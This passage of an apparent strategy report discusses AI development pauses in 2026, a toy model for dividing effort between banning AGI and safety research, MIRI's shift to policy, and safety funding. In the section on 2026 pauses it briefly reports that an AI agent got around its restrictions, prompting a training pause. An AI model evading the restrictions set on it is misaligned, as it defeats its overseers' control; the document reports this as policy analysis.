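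The real overhang would probably be smaller. A ban would stop many of the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, and companies would have less reason to buy chips. Governments could also end the pause gradually, allowing only small training runs at first and then repeatedly tripling the limit, with tests at each step. Five such steps would cover the 243-fold gap. But governments would have to resist pressure from developers who had waited five years and knew their rivals were about to start.

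Overhang is a much weaker objection to short pauses. On the same trend, algorithms improve by only about 14% in six weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were trying short pauses themselves, but they had little reason to commit to pausing in advance. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

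In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Several pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face that month. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

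On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development in nine hours that Saturday. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported mixed reactions from policymakers. Later that month, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

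Anthropic's next pause was unusual because no incident had prompted it. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments have continued, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time.

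Bostrom considers this kind of pause, in which a leading company spends some of its lead on safety, relatively attractive. It needs no inspectors, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up, but that also means it can't last long. In the model above, a worldwide stop of six weeks would raise s by only about a third of a percentage point. Anthropic's delay did not stop anyone else, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

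WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that, weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed could stop all its work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it would have at its old speed.

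Amodei doesn't expect voluntary pauses to be enough. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. In early December, this was still a proposal.

### Criticism from both sides

Critics worried about safety thought Anthropic was doing too little. Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei's strategy of setting a good example for the industry requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race, which encourages rivals to race harder. He considered even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more generous and credited the company with costly measures besides the delay.

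Outsiders can't easily check the pause either. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risks, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Its shares rose 15.9% the day the essay was published. Tech Trenches cautioned that index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors clearly didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

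People who wanted faster development objected to the proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thought that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would protect those companies from new competitors. The first complaint applies to any regulator, but it is more serious for one that can halt a whole industry. The second is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier developers, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the legal costs too.

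The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new releases, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and might not catch up. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

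The comparison is persuasive for a delay of a few months, so Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a weak reason to reject a delay that short. It supports a long delay by the United States alone much less. Even a 14-month lead would run out long before the 17 years in the model, so a 17-year delay would require China to stop as well.

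## How to divide effort between prevention and safety research

Even if safety research is worth something whenever a ban might fail, it may not deserve most of the available money and people. A funder who accepts the "do not rely on miracles" argument still has to decide whether to pay for another alignment researcher or another campaigner for a treaty. That decision depends on what one more person would add to each field, which can be very different from how much the field matters as a whole. For example, a hospital with twenty surgeons and no anaesthetist should hire an anaesthetist next, even though its patients come for surgery.

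### A hundred units of effort

Suppose the world has 100 units of effort, combining money and skilled work, and puts x of them into prevention and y into safety research. The chance of catastrophe is still F = (1 − p)(1 − s), where p is the chance that prevention succeeds and s is the chance of an acceptable outcome if somebody builds AGI. Assume for illustration that prevention work divides 1 − p by (1 + x/10) and safety research divides 1 − s by (1 + y/10)². Returns diminish in both fields. For example, the first ten units of prevention halve the chance that prevention fails, but the next ten remove only a third of what is left.

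One more unit of prevention cuts F by a fraction of roughly 1/(10 + x), and one more unit of safety research cuts it by roughly 2/(10 + y). Whenever one fraction is larger, moving effort to that field lowers F, so the two fractions are equal at the best split. Since x and y add up to 100, that happens at x = 30 and y = 70.

The table compares this split with some others. In the last column, alignment is harder, so safety effort divides 1 − s by only the square root of (1 + y/10).

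| Prevention | Safety research | F as a share of its initial value | The same, if alignment is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1/121 | 1/3.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 1/256 | 1/11.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/216 | 1/14.7 |
| 70 | 30 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The original assumptions heavily favour safety research, yet putting all effort into it leaves more than twice as much risk as the best split. Even reversing the best split, so that prevention gets 70 units, leaves slightly less risk than safety research alone. This is because the first units of effort in an empty field achieve much more than the last units in a crowded one. The reductions are far too large to be realistic, since an initial F of 20% would fall below 0.1%, but the same reasoning applies when both fields are much less productive.

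The best split doesn't depend on the initial values of p and s, because effort reduces each chance of failure by a proportion. The initial values would matter if each unit of effort added a fixed number of percentage points to p or s. But improving a system's reliability from 90% to 95% halves its failures, and usually takes more work than improving it from 50% to 55%, so a proportional reduction seems more realistic.

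A funder may not know which of the last two columns is right. An equal split does fairly well in both. If the columns are equally likely and F starts at the same level in each, average risk is lowest with about 63 units for prevention and 37 for safety research. Prevention gets more because nearly all the remaining risk is in the case where alignment is hard. A funder can therefore have good reason to favour prevention without thinking alignment is more likely than not to be hard. Counting the benefits of AGI, which F leaves out, would shift the split towards safety research.

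The best split applies to the whole world's effort, so an individual donor should look at what others have already done. Suppose others have spent 5 units on prevention and 60 on safety research. Under the original assumptions, the next unit of prevention cuts F by about 6.7%, and the next unit of safety research cuts it by about 2.9%. A donor with 20 units should give all of them to prevention, even if she thinks safety research should get most of the world's effort.

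### When one kind of work affects the other

The example treats the two fields as independent, but a ban that eventually fails can still give safety researchers more time. If prevention effort also divided 1 − s by the square root of (1 + x/10), the best split would move from 30% prevention and 70% safety research to about 41% and 59%.

Safety research can raise or lower p. If it reassured legislators and so multiplied 1 − p by the square root of (1 + y/10), the best split would be 38–62. If it alarmed them and divided 1 − p by the same amount, the best split would be about 24–76. None of these fairly strong effects moves the split by more than 12 units. So if safety research makes a ban less likely, that is usually a reason to shift some money away from it, but only a very large effect would justify stopping it.

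Safety research may need a delay to finish in time, and a delay does little good without safety research. A funder who funds only one could therefore waste most of the money.

A treaty may also have no effect until enough countries sign it. If prevention had no effect below 40 units, the best split would be 40 units for prevention and 60 for safety research, which is nearly as good as before. If it had no effect below 80 units, everything should go to safety research, because the remaining 20 units would be too few to make up for the research given up to get the treaty. People who think only a worldwide treaty can work should therefore ask whether the campaign can realistically get large enough, since a campaign that stops halfway takes resources from research without producing a ban.

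### Work that keeps its value

A funder can choose among several kinds of prevention work and several kinds of safety research. Some are useful whether or not governments ban AGI, while the usefulness of others depends on whether there is a ban. The entries below are judgements and assume that a ban would leave existing models in use, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

| Kind of work | A ban holds | A ban fails after some years | There is no ban |
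|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Needed if the ban is ever to end safely | High value, because theorists have had years to make progress without new models | High value if it succeeds in time, but it may be too slow |
| Work on current models | Modest value, because it makes permitted models safer | Uncertain, because the next systems may have a different design | High value, because the next systems will probably resemble today's |
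| Oversight | Modest value, for permitted models | High value at first, because developers may rush and have little time to align anything | High value for systems of roughly human ability |
| Evaluations | High value, because officials must decide which systems are too dangerous | High value, though testers will have to update old tests | High value if a bad result can stop a release |
| Tools to verify treaties | Essential, because the ban may hold only because of them | They have already bought time, and a second agreement could reuse them | Little value, unless governments later agree to slow down |
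| Policy and public advocacy | Essential for passing the ban and keeping it | They have already bought time, and can win rules for what follows | Can still win weaker measures, such as outside inspections |

Evaluations are the safest investment, because in all three futures people need to know what a system can do. Work on current models is riskier because its value depends more on timing. It is most useful if AGI arrives soon and looks like today's systems, and it may be out of date after a fifteen-year ban. Alignment theory is more useful if AGI arrives later or looks different, so a funder who pays for both is partly protected against being wrong about when AGI will arrive.

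Work on verification makes a ban more likely, because governments are readier to sign a treaty when inspectors have good tools. The last column leaves out this effect, so on its own it makes verification look like a poor investment. Someone who funds only what is useful without a ban will never fund the things that make a ban possible, and may then take the absence of a ban as proof that she was right.

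### Preparing for AGI that may not arrive

Steven Byrnes applies the reasoning about an uncertain ban to uncertainty about how AGI will be designed. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he introduces the safety problem for "brain-like" AGI, a hypothetical system that would learn and think roughly as a human brain does. Developers might reach AGI another way and never build such a system, and Byrnes therefore regards the work as contingency planning. Nobody knows which kind of AGI will come first, so somebody should be working out how to make each plausible kind safe.

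An unlikely scenario can deserve more effort than its probability suggests. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of resembling today's language models and a 20% chance of being brain-like, and that research on one kind doesn't help with the other. If both kinds start out equally dangerous and research has the squared returns of the original example, the best split of 100 units of safety research is about 64 for the more likely kind and 36 for the brain-like kind. If everyone worked on the more likely kind, about a fifth of the original risk would remain even if they made that kind completely safe.

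This reasoning has limits, because researchers can prepare only for designs they can describe in some detail, and many conceivable designs are too vague to study. Someone who works out how a brain-like system would think may also help others build one. Some research also carries over between designs. For example, a way of keeping a misbehaving system off the internet hardly depends on how the system learns. The case for contingency research is strongest when a design is plausible, few people are studying it, and the lessons from other systems probably won't apply.

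In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to how quickly some people go from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical safety research on a sudden, rapid advance in AI. He points out that the belief fits many futures. The dominant AI could be software, simulated human brains, or people who have gradually enhanced themselves. It might be as powerful as an elected government or limited only by the laws of physics, and it might take centuries to become dominant.

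Vinding doubts the common reply that people should concentrate on the rapid scenarios because more is at stake in them, even if they are less likely. A slow transition could also lock in humanity's values permanently, and people may have a better chance of influencing it without doing accidental harm. Anyone hoping to shape a single all-powerful system must also guess which system that will be. He suggests that people could instead build up flexible resources, such as money and a larger movement, to use when they know more. Or they could improve the wider setting in which companies develop AI, including institutions, diplomatic relations and public values.

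Vinding is right that the premise doesn't make technical safety work the top priority, and he doesn't claim that such work is a mistake. Better relations between the United States and China would help with both a ban and a safe launch. Saving money for later is harder to defend in 2026. It is a good idea if AGI is decades away, but if AGI arrives within a few years, the money may be spent too late to help.

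### How one institute reversed its priorities

MIRI has prioritized both prevention and safety research, at different times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) explains why it put research ahead of stopping other developers. MIRI mainly worried that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI with known and stable preferences. If so, keeping AI away from bad people would achieve little, because good people would fail too. Getting the goals nearly right would not be enough, just as getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend.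 MIRI wanted to start early because basic research takes a long time. It also wanted a careful project to have an advantage over careless ones, which it wrote "cannot be left up to chance".

Another reason to work on safety research was that the field was almost empty, so even a small team could make a large difference. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant speaking for MIRI said it needed to start making technical progress because no one else would.

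In December 2020, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that the research programme the institute had started in 2017 had "largely failed". In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) ranked policy and communications above research, and named an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as its policy goal. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

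The new hope came from events in 2023. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. These are signs that people were listening, but not evidence that they would sign a treaty. MIRI itself called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", though it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

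MIRI refused to rely on hope in both periods, but its view of the odds changed. The earlier arithmetic shows how such a change can reverse a priority. Suppose, using figures that are not MIRI's, that someone in 2013 put p at 5% and s at 30%. Raising s by one percentage point would cut F by 0.95 points, and raising p by one point would cut it by 0.7, so she should prefer research if both took the same effort. If by 2024 she put p at 10% and s at 5%, raising s by one point would cut F by 0.9 points and raising p by one point would cut it by 0.95, so prevention would be slightly better for the same effort.

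That difference is too small to explain such a large change of strategy. Beliefs about what effort can achieve matter more. Someone should give research 70 of the 100 units if they think it has the squared returns of the original example, but only 30 if they think it has the square-root returns of the last column. MIRI's years of failed research made it think alignment was the harder kind of problem.

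Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed. She thought MIRI's advantage in the medium and long term still lay in research, especially technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. She expected persuading the companies' decision-makers to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her caution has so far proved right about a ban. A commenter on the strategy update doubted that the record justified so much pessimism, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, MIRI's failure is mostly evidence about its own approach.

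Another commenter worried that alignment research might appear to make progress after MIRI had told everyone alignment was too hard. MIRI might then lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings, whether or not the progress was real. The automated alignment research of 2026 makes this a practical concern.

The institute did prepare in case its main plan failed. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It also continued some alignment research, though a member of its communications team said in a discussion started by Roko (2024) that there was much less than before. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), published a few months after the update, also gave technical governance research priority over alignment research.

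Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the official strategy. They think people should first enhance human minds and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at their present level of intelligence. This plan would need a very long ban and good luck in both neuroscience and diplomacy.

A small institute like MIRI can specialize in prevention without leaving the world unprepared, because others can do the alignment research. If the whole field had followed MIRI, a failed ban would have left people with almost no alignment research to use.

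### Where the people and money go

The field has grown a lot since MIRI was nearly alone in it. A rough count from September 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, policy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count covers organizations that focus on AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar work under another name. It also includes some people in broader institutes who spend little time on advanced AI.

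Non-technical work grew faster, but most of it doesn't aim at prevention. Only about 45 of the 500 people worked at PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or MIRI, which campaign for a halt or a ban. Many of the others study or draft regulation, which could support either a ban or a safer AGI. If headcount measured effort and the invented returns in the original example were right, one more campaigner would cut F about three times as much as one more safety researcher. Nobody knows the real returns, but the present balance is right only if campaigning for a ban is much less productive than the example assumes.

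Funding has grown even faster. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on oversight, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

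Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, compares the main funders. Many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, governance and training new people |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Defences against biological and cyber attacks, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
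| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors, and its own fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including cooperation with China |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mainly extinction risk from AI, including ways to restrict it |
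| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on trustworthy AI |

Including the smaller funders, the totals are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund counted everything in two of Coefficient's funds, which also cover governance. The bulletin doesn't divide the money between technical and governance work.

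Coefficient Giving's own pages give only a hint of the division. Its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* says a new team will build up institutions and cross-party coalitions for governing AI. Coefficient expects the team's grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, sometimes much more. That is small beside a billion, although part of the billion pays to train people who go on to work in policy.

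Of the funders in the table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to supporting prevention. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculated that 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million went to AI. Founding donor Jaan Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, committees with a veto, and hardware controls and other constructive projects. The fund has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security. The OpenAI Foundation is the furthest from supporting prevention. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to fund a campaign to ban the AGI that OpenAI is trying to build.

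Some research groups are adding governance to their technical work. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the non-profit FAR.AI announced plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a technical governance division. This approach makes sense while nobody knows whether a ban will pass, because people who understand how models work can also help write standards or design inspections.

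Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says its main constraint is staff time, so money may no longer be what limits its progress. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without another hire the money would usually stay unspent for longer. Recruiters have a reason to make the job sound important, but the growth in the budget makes the claim believable. Hiring one more person who can tell good projects from bad ones may therefore achieve more than spending another million dollars on technical safety.

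Coefficient is also spending quickly because it thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organizations need time to hire and plan. It considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years, whereas Vinding suggested saving money for later.

Donors can't move money freely between prevention and safety research. American charities face legal limits on lobbying, and MIRI has said that its charitable status restricts what it can do to get laws passed. A donor who wants a ban may have to give to a different kind of organization and lose the tax deduction. Even donors who consider the two causes equally promising therefore have a financial reason to choose research.
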